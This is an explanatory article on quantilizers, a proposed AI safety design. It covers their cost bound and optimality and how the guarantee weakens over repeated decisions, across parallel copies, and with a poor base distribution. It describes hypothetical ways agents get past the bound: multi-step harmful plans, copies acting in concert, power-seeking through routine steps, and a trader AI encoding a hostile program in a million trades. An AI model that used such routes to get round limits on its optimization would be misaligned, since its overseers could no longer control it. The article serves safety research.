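# How a quantilizer's safety guarantee weakens with repeated decisions, the creation of other agents, and a poor base distribution

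## What a quantilizer is and what its cost bound promises

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that takes a distribution of actions its designers trust, ranks the actions by a stated goal, and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction q, instead of always choosing the best-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea in online posts in 2015 and in a paper for an AAAI-16 workshop. Interest in the design rests mostly on a theorem about harm that the stated goal leaves out. Under the theorem, the agent's expected amount of such harm is at most 1/q times what the trusted distribution would cause.

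### Why maximizing an incomplete goal goes wrong

The usual model of an ideal agent in AI is the expected utility maximizer. For each available action, it calculates the average score that a utility function gives to the results, and it takes the action with the highest average. This causes problems when the utility function omits something. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose goal has no term for market crashes, so nothing in the goal counts against crashing the market to make money.

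Milder versions have turned up in real systems for years. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several: a learning agent in the boat game Coastrunners that circled to hit one boost instead of finishing the race, simulated walkers that evolved large legs and then fell over to gain speed, and simulated swimmers that drew free energy from errors in the physics engine. A research agenda by Taylor et al. (2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general reason. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of them.

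In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), an omission as small as one state can be catastrophic. The paper models a world with finitely many states, in which training guarantees only that the agent's values and human values disagree on at most a certain share of them. If humans rate no state as perfect and do not rate all states alike, a catastrophic set of values can pass training as soon as that limit allows one wrong state. Values are catastrophic in this sense if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as the agent's optimizing power grows without limit. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches and so four settings. The agent agrees with the humans about three settings but gives its top score to the fourth, in which both trains turn and collide. The result shows what training could let through but not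 how often that would happen, and an error on one state does this much damage only if it lifts a terrible state to the top.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed, misspecified goal about outcomes will end in catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. Doing great harm takes skill, which a humanoid robot with an untrained network lacks, so it falls over and lies there. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting capability by the right amount can avert the catastrophe and still give valuable outcomes, which leaves open what kind of limit to use. Cross and colleagues name quantilizers as one design worth pursuing.

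An older answer is the satisficer, economist Herbert Simon's idea of an agent that accepts any action whose score clears a threshold. Taylor et al. point out that if such an agent is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which easily clears the threshold. A quantilizer adds a standard of what is ordinary, because a threshold sets only a minimum score and doesn't limit how strange the agent's methods may be.

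### The rule

The designers supply a base distribution γ, which gives a probability to every available action; a proxy utility U, the stated goal, which gives every action a score; and a number q between 0 and 1. The agent then does the following:

1. It ranks the actions by U.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up the probabilities that γ gives to the actions, until the total reaches q. It discards everything below that point.
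3. It draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ.

The fraction q is therefore a fraction of probability, which can differ greatly from a fraction of the number of actions. The quantilizer takes action a with probability Q(a), which is γ(a)/q for every action wholly above the cut-off and 0 for every action below it. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. When actions tie at the cut-off, Carey orders them arbitrarily, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the remainder among them in proportion to the base distribution. Everything below holds under either convention.

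At q = 1, the agent samples its actions from the base distribution γ. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action to which γ gives any probability. MIRI suggests using a γ that weights each possible action by how likely a human is to take it. If the goal is to lower cancer rates, for example, raising the rate of some other fatal illness might score well, but a human would hardly ever do it, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either.

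The table below illustrates the arithmetic with the railway junction. The two columns of values come from Cross and colleagues, and the base distribution describes an invented human dispatcher who sets up a collision once in 10,000 times. The last column is for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

| Switch setting | Value to humans | U | γ | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7000 | 0.999 |
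| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2000 | 0 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0999 | 0 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The crash has the highest U, so it comes first and uses 0.0001 of the 0.1 allowance. Running both trains straight comes next and fills the remaining 0.0999. Dividing these amounts by 0.1 gives the last column. A maximizer with the same U crashes the trains every time. The quantilizer crashes them once in 1,000 times, ten times as often as the dispatcher. Its average result is still better than the dispatcher's by human judgment (about 0.90 against 0.81), because it drops the needless turns.

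### The cost bound

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning the harm that U does not record. The two-line proof requires c(a) ≥ 0 for every action.

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = E_γ[c]/q.

The first line follows from the rule, which gives a kept action probability γ(a)/q, a discarded action probability zero, and an action on the cut-off something in between. The density ratio, which is how many times more likely an action is under the quantilizer than under γ, therefore never exceeds 1/q. The second line comes from multiplying both sides by each action's cost and summing over actions, which preserves the inequality because no cost is negative. A 0.1-quantilizer thus has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of its base, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

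Taylor's 2015 forerunner of the paper, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, makes this argument about a machine that prints burritos and might print a poisonous or far more dangerous one. It measures the highest density ratio in "bits of unnaturalness", the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. A 0.01-quantilizer has a ratio of at most 100, or about 6.6 bits.

If c is 1 for actions that lead to some disaster and 0 for all others, expected cost is the chance of disaster, so the bound limits that chance too. As an illustration, suppose a trading assistant's base distribution is the spread of trades that the firm's human traders would make, and its U is forecast profit. One human choice in a million causes a disaster that the forecast does not include. With q = 0.01, the assistant's chance of disaster on a single choice is at most 100 times the human rate, or one in ten thousand. It reaches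 that figure only if every disastrous trade is in the top 1% by forecast profit. If disasters are unrelated to forecast profit, the chance stays near one in a million, and if no disastrous trade is in the top 1%, it is zero. With a q of one in a million, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies.

How small to make q depends on how much more profit the extra selectivity brings. Suppose the disaster costs other people $100 million, so that the expected hidden cost of a human choice is $100. The next table compares invented profit forecasts with the largest expected hidden cost that the bound allows.

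| q | Average forecast profit | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
| 0.1 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.01 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.001 | $80,000 | $100,000 | −$20,000 |

The cost column grows tenfold at each step while profit grows ever more slowly, so the best guarantee comes at an intermediate value of q. This is typical, because if the base distribution has any hidden cost, the allowed cost grows without limit as q approaches zero, and U would have to rise at least as fast to offset it. When U is nearly flat across the base distribution, the best choice is q = 1, since being selective gains little and can lose a lot.

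### Why no other rule with the same limit scores higher

Taylor also proved that no rule for choosing actions has a higher expected U than the q-quantilizer if the rule's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of γ for every non-negative c.

For the proof, let the hidden cost be 1 for one action a and 0 for every other action. The expected cost is then the probability of taking a, which is γ(a) under the base distribution, so the rule can give a a probability of at most γ(a)/q. The same limit applies to every action. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the rule gets the most U by giving the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until none is left, which is what the quantilizer does.

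The bound allows for the worst case, in which an adversary decides how to distribute the hidden cost among actions. The adversary knows γ, U and the agent's action probabilities, but not the outcome of the random draw, and must keep the expected cost under γ at or below k. The adversary does the most damage by putting all of the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor relative to γ. If a maximizer chooses an action with a probability of one in a billion under γ, it can lose a billion times k. A quantilizer's expected cost is at most k/q, because every action it keeps in full is 1/q times as likely as under γ, and no action's probability rises by a larger factor. Taylor et al. describe the assumption as "the least convenient possible cost function" among those that give the average action little expected cost.

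Assuming an adversary who hides costs in the worst possible place is partly reasonable, even though nobody is actually hiding them. Ranking actions by U favours those that U overrates, and an action can be overrated precisely because it does damage that U leaves out. But the hidden costs of a real task will seldom be in the worst possible place, so for most tasks the bound will overstate the danger.

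The adversary also explains why rules that look similar give no comparable protection. If a rule ever takes an action that has zero probability under γ, the adversary can give that action unlimited cost without changing the average under γ. Carey notes that this problem affects many schemes that mix imitation with optimization. When there is a continuum of actions, each single action has probability zero under γ. The random draw is therefore essential to the guarantee, and an agent that instead settles on the one action with the best weighted sum of high U and closeness to human behaviour has no lower bound on its performance. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) calls quantilization closely related to KL regularization, a training penalty that keeps chatbots such as ChatGPT near a trusted model. A quantilizer caps the density ratio for each action separately, but KL divergence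 averages the logarithm of that ratio, so a few actions can still become much more likely under a KL penalty.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists quantilizers among ways to limit optimization, but says the cap will probably reduce performance too much to be a cost-effective safety measure, because it applies equally to all of the system's planning. By Taylor's theorem, a designer who knows nothing about where the hidden costs lie cannot avoid this loss at any given ratio. A method that loses less performance has to use some knowledge of which actions are dangerous, and whether that knowledge is available will vary from task to task.

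### What the proof assumes

The proof does not require U to be accurate, or the designers to know c, or the agent to be weak. What it does require is this:

- **One draw.** The factor 1/q applies to a single choice from γ. Over a series of T decisions the factors can multiply.
- **Costs that are never negative.** U may leave out harms, but it may not leave out benefits.
- **A low expected cost under γ.** The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's own hidden cost. If that is large, a hundred times as much is no comfort.
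- **Sampling from the true γ.** An agent that works from an estimate of γ has a density ratio of at most 1/q against the estimate. Against the real thing the ratio could be anything.
- **A complete cost figure.** c(a) has to include everything that follows from the action, however late, and whatever is done by any program that the action sets running. With a narrower c the inequality still holds, but for a smaller quantity than the one people care about.

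Most of these concern the setting in which a designer uses a quantilizer. The requirement on the sign of the costs is different because the second line of the proof depends on it. Carey worked out what happens without it.

### When U leaves out benefits as well as harms

Carey defines a "robust reward problem", in which the agent's true performance is U plus a hidden reward drawn from a range of possibilities. The hidden reward is the negative of the hidden cost, so true performance is U(a) − c(a). The agent also has demonstrations, which play the role of γ. These are assumed to be "k-adequate", meaning that the expected hidden cost under γ is at most k. The rationale is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will then show them in practice. The goal is to find the strategy with the best guaranteed performance, which is the highest expected U − c under the worst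 c that fits these conditions. That strategy depends on the range of possible hidden rewards.

If hidden rewards can never be positive, this is Taylor's case, and the guarantee of a q-quantilizer is E_Q[U] − k/q. Carey extends it to hidden rewards with a ceiling b, so that an action may do some unrecorded good but never more than b. The guarantee becomes

E_Q[U] − k/q − b·(1 − q)/q.

The bound follows from adding b to every hidden cost, which makes them all non-negative so that the ordinary bound applies. Subtracting b again at the end leaves the extra term. Within this class, a quantilizer with a suitable q still has the best guarantee. But the extra term can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary trades do other people up to $1,000 of good that the profit forecast does not count. At q = 0.01, each dollar of possible hidden benefit takes $99 off the guarantee, and the trading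 assistant's guaranteed net value falls from $40,000 to −$59,000. At q = 0.1, it falls from $19,000 to $10,000, which is now the best figure in the table. The guarantee falls because benefits can offset harms in the average. An average hidden cost of $100 might be the net result of $1,100 of harm and $1,000 of good, and the agent may multiply the harm by 100 without multiplying the good.

Now suppose that no action does more than b of unrecorded harm, but some may do unlimited unrecorded good. Plain maximization guarantees max U − b, because the top-scoring action may do the full harm b. Imitation guarantees E_γ[U] − k. Carey shows that no strategy has a guarantee above the larger of these two figures. His theorem states that none exceeds either figure, but his proof gives a weighted average of them, which supports only the weaker claim. A quantilizer guarantees only E_Q[U] − b, which is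 never more than the maximizer's guarantee. It discards some actions altogether, so the adversary can assign the full harm b to every action it keeps and put all the compensating good in the discarded ones.

The better choice of the two depends on the size of b. Suppose, for illustration, that the best available trade has a forecast profit of $100,000. If no trade can do more than $30,000 of hidden harm, maximizing guarantees $70,000, compared with $20,000 for the 0.01-quantilizer and $900 for imitation. If the possible harm is $100 million, maximizing guarantees only that the loss won't exceed $99.9 million, so the $900 from imitation is a better guarantee.

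If costs have neither a lower nor an upper bound, only exact imitation of γ has any guarantee. An agent that departs from γ must take some action more often than γ does and another less often. The adversary can assign a harm to the first action and a benefit to the second, sized to cancel on average under γ. The agent then has an expected loss, because it incurs the harm more often and gets the benefit less often. Doubling both the harm and the benefit doubles this loss and leaves the average under γ at zero, so the loss has no limit. This works against quantilizers with q = 0.99 and q = 0.01 alike.

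A strategy without a guarantee can still do well, and in Carey's experiments quantilizers did better than plain optimizers even where the theory gave them no advantage. But the theorems do show which tasks the cost bound is informative for. It suits a narrow task in which U already records nearly all the good that ordinary actions do and mainly omits ways for things to go wrong. It is a poor fit for an open-ended task with consequences lasting decades, because everyday actions then have large effects, both good and bad. In the burrito post's extreme example, making a single burrito is as likely to change the course of history for the better as for the worse, so the effects cancel on average. Yet an agent that only doubles the probability of some burritos, which is one bit of unnaturalness, could exclude the entire half with good effects.

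A designer can make the assumption true by definition, by counting as cost only the amount by which an action turns out worse than doing nothing, and counting zero when it turns out better. This cost is never negative, so the two-line proof holds. But the base distribution can then have a high expected cost even when its harms and benefits cancel out. Suppose half of all ordinary choices secretly do $1 million of good and the other half $1 million of harm. Their net hidden cost is zero, but their average cost under the new definition is $500,000 a choice, and a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may double it. The new definition also ignores lost benefits. A reader commenting on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* objected that a limit on losses doesn't limit how much less total utility a quantilizer may achieve than an agent that acts at random from the base distribution. The reader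 still thought the idea excellent, expecting most quantilized actions to avoid the edge cases where the largest losses lie, but acknowledged that there was no guarantee for those losses.

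## What happens to the bound over a series of decisions

The proof of the cost bound covers one draw from γ. An agent that trades stocks decides every day or every minute, and the simplest design applies the top-q rule to each decision. This step-by-step quantilizing keeps each decision's density ratio at or below 1/q. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games", meaning decision problems that the agent faces over and over. How poorly they behave depends on whether each decision causes harm by itself or only in combination with others.

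### Harms that add up

Suppose an agent makes T decisions, and the hidden cost of the whole series is a sum, c = c₁(a₁) + … + c_T(a_T), in which each term depends on one decision only. Suppose also that the decisions are independent, so that Monday's trade changes neither the options nor the risks on Tuesday. The bound then holds for each term, and adding the terms gives

E_Q[c] = Σ E_Q[c_t] ≤ Σ E_γ[c_t]/q = E_γ[c]/q.

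However long the series runs, the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times the human one, but both grow with the number of decisions, T. For example, the trading assistant with q = 0.01 has at most a one in ten thousand chance of disaster on a single choice, compared with one in a million for human traders. Over 250 daily choices, its chance is at most 2.5%, and theirs is 0.025%. Over ten years, its chance is at most about 22%, and theirs is about 0.25%.

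A firm that accepts at most a 0.1% risk of disaster per year must therefore choose q based on the risk over the whole year. Its human traders already run a 0.025% risk, and the firm's limit is four times that, so q must be at least 0.25.

Independence is a strong assumption, since a trade usually changes what the trader owns the next morning. A weaker guarantee holds without it. If a human's expected cost is at most k in every situation the agent might reach, and each step's cost depends only on that step and its situation, the agent's total expected cost is at most T·k/q. This condition is strict because it covers situations that humans hardly ever reach. An assistant that picks from the top 1% of trades every day may, after two months, hold a portfolio nobody at the firm has ever held. Human traders who are careful with an ordinary portfolio might be guessing with that one, and their good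 record in ordinary years is little evidence of how they would do.

### Harms that take several steps

Let h_t stand for everything that has happened before decision t. Under the base distribution, the probability of a whole course of events is the product of γ(a_t | h_t) over all T decisions, multiplied by the probabilities of the world's responses along the way. For the quantilizer, Q(a_t | h_t) replaces γ(a_t | h_t). The world responds to the same actions with the same probabilities in both cases, so those factors cancel when one product is divided by the other:

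Q(course)/γ(course) = Π Q(a_t | h_t)/γ(a_t | h_t) ≤ (1/q)^T.

The two-line proof of the cost bound also works for sequences of events instead of single actions, giving E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]·(1/q)^T for any nonnegative cost. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) ties the guarantee on hidden cost to a strategy's largest density ratio, which can grow exponentially over a series of decisions.

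For an illustration, suppose that three steps together ruin the trading firm and its lenders. The trader borrows heavily against the firm's holdings, moves the money into a thinly traded stock, and cancels the standing order that would sell if the price fell. Each step is harmless without the other two, and a human trader takes each with a probability of 1%, whatever came before. The humans thus cause the disaster once in a million attempts. If each step has the highest profit forecast when its turn comes, it fills the entire allowance of a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and the agent takes all three with certainty. At larger values of q the worst case is milder:

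| q | Chance of each step | Chance of all three | Multiple of the human chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100% | certain | 1,000,000 |

The agent never breaks its limit. A human would take each of its actions one time in a hundred. If the agent had instead drawn once from complete three-step plans, also with q = 0.01, its chance of picking the ruinous plan would have been at most one in ten thousand.

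When the decisions are independent and the harm depends on only m of them, the exponent is m instead of T. Even then, the bound becomes useless at small values of m. If humans cause a disaster one time in a million, the bound reaches 100% at m = 3 with q = 0.01, at m = 6 with q = 0.1, and at m = 20 with q = 0.5.

Whether the agent starts such a plan depends partly on what it expects to do later. Suppose the full combination has a forecast profit of $10 million and the first two steps earn nothing on their own. If the agent assumes that human traders will make the remaining choices, the first step is worth only $1,000, because they would complete the plan once in 10,000 times. The agent discards that step, since an average trade earns about as much. If the agent correctly assumes that it will make the remaining choices itself and complete the plan, the first step is worth $10 million and goes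 to the top of the ranking. Scoring each action as though humans will take over tomorrow therefore gives some protection against long plans. This protection is fragile, because if a colleague happens to take the first step, the second is worth $100,000 even on the assumption that a human will make the last choice, and the third is worth the full $10 million.

### Taylor's two games and the million trades

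Taylor first compared the two ways of quantilizing on a very small problem. A player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score, and the base distribution γ makes every number equally likely. The player does this twice, with q = 1/8. Quantilizing each round separately means naming two numbers above 0.875. Only 1/64 of all pairs meet this condition, so if the hidden cost lies entirely on them, the player incurs 64 times the cost of the base distribution. Quantilizing once over pairs means drawing from the eighth of all pairs that sum to at least 1.5, which limits the cost to 8 times that of the base distribution. The separate draws earn more, an average of 1.875 against 1.667, because quantilizing twice is in effect much more selective than q suggests.

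If costs are additive across the rounds, Taylor's calculation also gives a factor of 8 for the separate draws, as derived above. Taylor then gave an example in which the additive assumption fails badly. In it, an AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one Google share, and γ gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer appends a 0 to a file whenever the AI buys and a 1 whenever it sells, and after a million entries it runs the file as a program. If the AI times its trades to write the code of a hostile AI, the computer will run that code. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under γ, so assuming additive costs implies that the AI's cost is at most twice that of trading by coin flip, but the density ratio over the whole series is 2 to the power of a million.

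Taylor did not expect step-by-step quantilizing to produce this outcome, and thought intuitively that it was usually safe. The example is a counterexample to an assumption about costs, and it left Taylor looking for an intermediate assumption that would permit something like step-by-step quantilizing but rule out the trader that writes programs. One candidate is a limit on how many decisions can combine to do harm. If the decisions are independent and the total cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m of them, applying the product rule to each term shows that the ratio is at most (1/q)^m. With m = 2 and q = 0.1, the ratio is at most 100 for a series of any length, but m is hard to know.

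### Whether real harms need such coordination

A natural objection is that the worst case is absurd, because an adversary who can place all the harm on one of 2^1,000,000 possible courses of events has far more freedom than one who must choose among a day's trades. A profit forecast for Google shares is unrelated to any source code, so nothing pushes the trades toward a dangerous file, and most sequences of good trades are probably harmless.

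Experience with humans also rules out many of the simpler combinations. If the three steps that ruin the firm have lasting effects, a trader can take them in any order over the year. A human who takes each step on 1% of days then has about a 78% chance of taking all three within a 250-day year. Firms with human traders would collapse so often that nobody would call the traders' behaviour a low-cost base. If the steps must instead fall on three consecutive days in the right order, the human chance over the year is about 0.025%, and the danger could go unnoticed. The remaining concern is combinations that people rarely complete by accident because they need many steps or exact timing.

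An agent can combine individual actions into a harmful sequence without planning to, if it favours the same kind of action every time. Suppose that human traders buy or sell a certain stock with equal probability each day, and that buying it on twenty days in a row would leave the firm with a position large enough to bring down its lenders. Human traders would do this in about one in a million twenty-day periods. If the forecast for the stock is slightly favourable throughout, a quantilizer with q = 0.5, which is about as mild a setting as anyone would use, buys on all twenty days. Human departures from the average partly cancel over time, but the quantilizer's accumulate because it ranks its options by the same U every day.

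Real traders would become nervous as the position grew, which is a better safeguard than the improbability of a conspiracy. The bound for each step is relative to what a human would do in the same situation, after the same history. If a human who had already bought for fifteen days would buy again with a probability of only 1%, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 would buy with a probability of at most 2%, and the run would most likely end there. In the three-step case, a trader who noticed the danger after two steps might take the third with a probability of only one in a million, and the quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then take it with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. This protection requires a base distribution γ that depends on the whole history and remains accurate in situations that humans rarely enter. A distribution that records only how often people buy and sell on an average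 day would not provide it.

The harms that most worry AI safety researchers may also score well under U. Control over money or computers helps with almost any goal, and an agent can gain it through a series of steps that each look routine. Taylor et al. propose studying a milder version of this problem by building environments like the classic Atari games, with bugs that a player can exploit only through a particularly clever sequence of actions, and seeing which agents score well without exploiting them. Such tests would show how often step-by-step quantilizing produces a harmful sequence when that sequence raises the score, which can't be learned from the worst-case bound.

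### Many copies acting at once

The same bound applies to decisions made simultaneously. If n copies of a quantilizer each make one decision at the same time, their probabilities multiply, so any particular set of choices is at most (1/q)^n times as likely as under the base distribution. For harms that add up, only the number of decisions matters. For example, a thousand copies of the trading assistant with q = 0.01 make 250,000 choices in a year, and at one disaster in ten thousand choices they may cause 25 disasters on average. The same number of human traders would cause an average of one every four years.

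Harms that need several actors, such as a market crash, which usually takes many sellers, are more troubling. Copies that share the same U and the same information will rank their options in the same order. Suppose a crash follows if three large funds dump the same stock on the same morning, and the manager of each fund would do so with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. Three quantilizers may do it with certainty, just as one quantilizer may take three steps in a row. The nervousness of human traders helps less here. A single agent that has bought for fifteen days works from a γ that reflects those fifteen days, but copies that act at the same moment cannot respond to one another, so each faces a situation that looks ordinary.

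Human fund managers are not fully independent either, because they read the same news and sometimes panic together. A base distribution that describes the whole crowd would include these panics, so the human chance of a crash would be higher and the copies' chance would be a smaller multiple of it. Sampling each copy's actions from a model of one manager leaves out this comparison with the crowd.

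The random draws also have to be independent. If the copies run the same random number generator from the same starting value, they make the same choice every time, and the ratio can exceed (1/q)^n. Suppose q = 0.01 and an action in the top 1% has a base probability of one in ten thousand. Three independent humans all choose it once in 10¹² times. Three copies that share one draw all choose it once in a hundred times, which is 10¹⁰ times as often. With independent draws, the limit would be 10⁶ times as often. Copies that the agent launches itself may not quantilize at all.

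### Counting the departure in bits

Taking logarithms turns products into sums, which makes long series easier to handle. Each decision adds at most log₂(1/q) of Taylor's bits of unnaturalness, or about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes about 20 bits. Three decisions can add that many, and a year of 250 decisions can add about 1,660.

*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) uses the same sum in a model of decision makers with limited reasoning. The agent starts from a prior distribution over actions. At each step, it receives the utility of its chosen action minus a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gave that action and the action's prior probability. The penalties add up over the sequence, and the value of an early action includes what it makes possible later. Because the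 penalty applies on average and the agent can move as far from the prior as it finds worthwhile, the model resembles the KL penalty used on chatbots more than a quantilizer.

The bit count also leads to an argument against quantilizers as such. Take a perfect maximizer that can choose any strategy whose description fits into n bits. The argument is that, up to a constant number of extra bits, this agent does as well at any goal as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. It runs in both directions:

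- **The quantilizer keeps up with the maximizer.** Suppose the base distribution picks strategies at random in such a way that one with an n-bit description comes up with a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, for some small constant C. The maximizer's favourite strategy then has at least that probability too. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ has an allowance that this one strategy could fill, so everything it keeps scores at least as well.
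- **The maximizer keeps up with the quantilizer.** A short program can produce a long list of strategies that look like random draws from the base. About one entry in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so a list ten times as long as 2ⁿ almost certainly contains one, with a chance of failure of about one in 22,000. Giving its position takes n bits and a few more, and the maximizer is free to name that entry or something better.

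If this is right, quantilizing is equivalent to putting a powerful maximizer behind a narrow output channel, an idea that many safety researchers had already judged inadequate. A 6.6-bit channel can't carry even one letter of ordinary computer text, but a 1,660-bit channel can carry about 200 characters, enough for a short program or a carefully worded instruction to a person.

Whether the argument holds depends on the base distribution. Its first half needs a base that gives a fair chance to every strategy with a short description, including the catastrophic ones. For example, if a humanoid robot has to make coffee and γ consists of random motor commands, nearly every draw leaves the robot twitching on the floor, and q has to be astronomically small before any coffee appears. At that point the quantilizer is choosing from an enormous range of behaviour that no human has vetted. If γ is instead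 the behaviour of people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 easily beats them. It is still equivalent to a superintelligence with an output of 2 bits, but these bits only select among human attempts at making coffee. The top-q rule also restricts the agent to using its bits to raise U, whereas a maximizer behind a channel might use them for anything, or look for a second channel.

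This reply is convincing for one decision but less so for a long series, because a human base makes each decision safer without limiting what many decisions can do together. In Taylor's example, the trader's base is a fair coin that chooses between buying and selling one share. That base is harmless, but each trade can encode one bit, so a million trades can encode any program a million bits long.

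### The price of holding the total ratio fixed

A designer who cannot rule out harmful combinations could fix the ratio for the whole series and divide it among the decisions. To keep the total ratio to 100, the bits must add up to at most 6.64. If every decision gets the same share, q must be 100 to the power of −1/T. The table gives the results, along with the average score for an illustrative task whose scores under γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

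| Decisions (T) | Largest safe selectivity: q | Share of options discarded | Average score per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 37% | 0.685 |
| 50 | 0.912 | 8.8% | 0.544 |
| 250 | 0.982 | 1.8% | 0.509 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.502 |

With 250 decisions, the agent may drop only the worst options that make up 1.8% of the probability under γ, and it then scores hardly better than plain imitation, which scores 0.500. This could still help in a job where rare blunders cause most of the losses, provided that U gives those blunders low scores, but it is almost useless for an agent meant to find unusually good actions.

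The agent need not divide the allowance equally among the days. It could imitate humans on 249 days and use q = 0.01 on the remaining one, or use q = 0.1 on two days and imitate humans on the rest, and the total ratio would still be at most 100. When all days have equal stakes, equal shares raise the year's total score by about 2.3 points in the illustration, while a single day at q = 0.01 raises it by 0.5. If one day's decision counts a hundred times as much as any other, using q = 0.01 on that day raises the total by about 50 points, while equal shares raise it by about 3.

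The bound depends on what counts as one decision. A day's trading is a single decision if the agent picks a complete list of orders in the morning, and hundreds of decisions if it picks each order or keystroke separately. With q = 0.01, the bound allows a ratio of 100 for the day in the first case and, if the agent picks 200 orders separately, a ratio of 10⁴⁰⁰ in the second. Calling an agent a 0.01-quantilizer therefore means little until its designers specify what counts as one decision.

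Holding the total ratio fixed also limits how often the agent can succeed, because the bound applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If human researchers with the same resources would find a cure for some cancer once in a billion attempts, an agent with a total ratio of 100 would find it at most once in ten million. An agent that applies q = 0.01 afresh at every step could in principle be certain to find the cure within five decisions, because the bound grows by a factor of 100 with each decision, as it did over the three decisions that ruined the trading firm.

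## Limiting the whole policy instead of each step

If an agent chooses once among complete policies, instead of choosing at each step, its ratios don't multiply. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every situation, so a single choice of policy covers a whole year of trading. Choosing this way brings the total ratio back down to 1/q, but the agent gains much less from being selective.

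### One draw for the whole series

The method needs a base distribution over policies. If γ(a | h) describes what human traders do after each history h, a designer can build a fixed policy by drawing one action from γ in advance for every possible history. An agent that follows a policy drawn this way produces each course of events exactly as often as human traders do. The quantilizer ranks all such policies by their expected total U and draws one from the top fraction q.

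Let γ(π) be the probability of drawing plan π from the base, and let P(course | π) be the probability that plan π leads to a particular course of events. Then

Q(course) = Σ Q(π)·P(course | π) ≤ Σ (γ(π)/q)·P(course | π) = γ(course)/q.

The agent's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the human's, regardless of the number of decisions, T, and even if the cost depends on a complicated combination of them. In Taylor's share-trading example, coin flips produce any particular million-bit program with probability 2 to the power of −1,000,000, and a whole-policy quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it with at most 100 times that probability.

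To illustrate the loss of performance, suppose an agent plays 250 independent rounds and the payoffs of human choices in each round follow a normal distribution. The table gives the agent's expected gain over human players, in standard deviations of one round's payoff.

| Method | Largest ratio for the whole series | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% in every round | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 666 |
| Top 1% of complete sequences | 100 | 42 |
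| Top 98.2% in every round | 100 | 11 |
| Top 1% in one round, imitation in the others | 100 | 2.7 |

The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and 250 such gains add up to 666. The total of 250 independent payoffs has a standard deviation of √250, or about 15.8, because good and bad rounds partly cancel. The top 1% of totals therefore averages 2.67 × 15.8 = 42 above the mean. With four times as many rounds, the step-by-step gain would quadruple, while the whole-policy gain would only double.

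The second and third methods both keep exactly 1% of the probability that γ gives to complete sequences. Dropping the worst 1.8% of options in every round keeps the sequences with no very bad rounds. Whole-policy quantilizing keeps the sequences with the highest totals, which may include a few very bad rounds among many good ones. Taylor's optimality theorem, applied to sequences instead of actions, implies that no rule with a total ratio of 100 can gain more than 42.

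That figure holds only if the agent can compare complete sequences before the first round. A real trader's options depend on news that has not arrived yet, so a fixed plan must include a response to every possible piece of news. Suppose each round may bring any of 100 equally likely pieces of news, and a plan holds an independently drawn human response to each. Good and bad responses within a plan then largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the plans' expected totals falls from 15.8 to 1.6. The top 1% of plans gain only 4.2, less than the agent would gain by dividing its allowance equally among the rounds.

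The agent can recover the loss by waiting for the news and then favouring actions that make a total in the top 1% more likely. Let p(h) be the probability that humans with history h will finish with such a total, and p(h, a) the same probability after they also take action a. The agent chooses a with probability γ(a | h)·p(h, a)/p(h). In a run that ends in the top 1%, p rises from 1% at the start to 100% at the end, so the ratios multiply to exactly 100. If the spread of payoffs is the same whatever the news, the agent gains the full 42.

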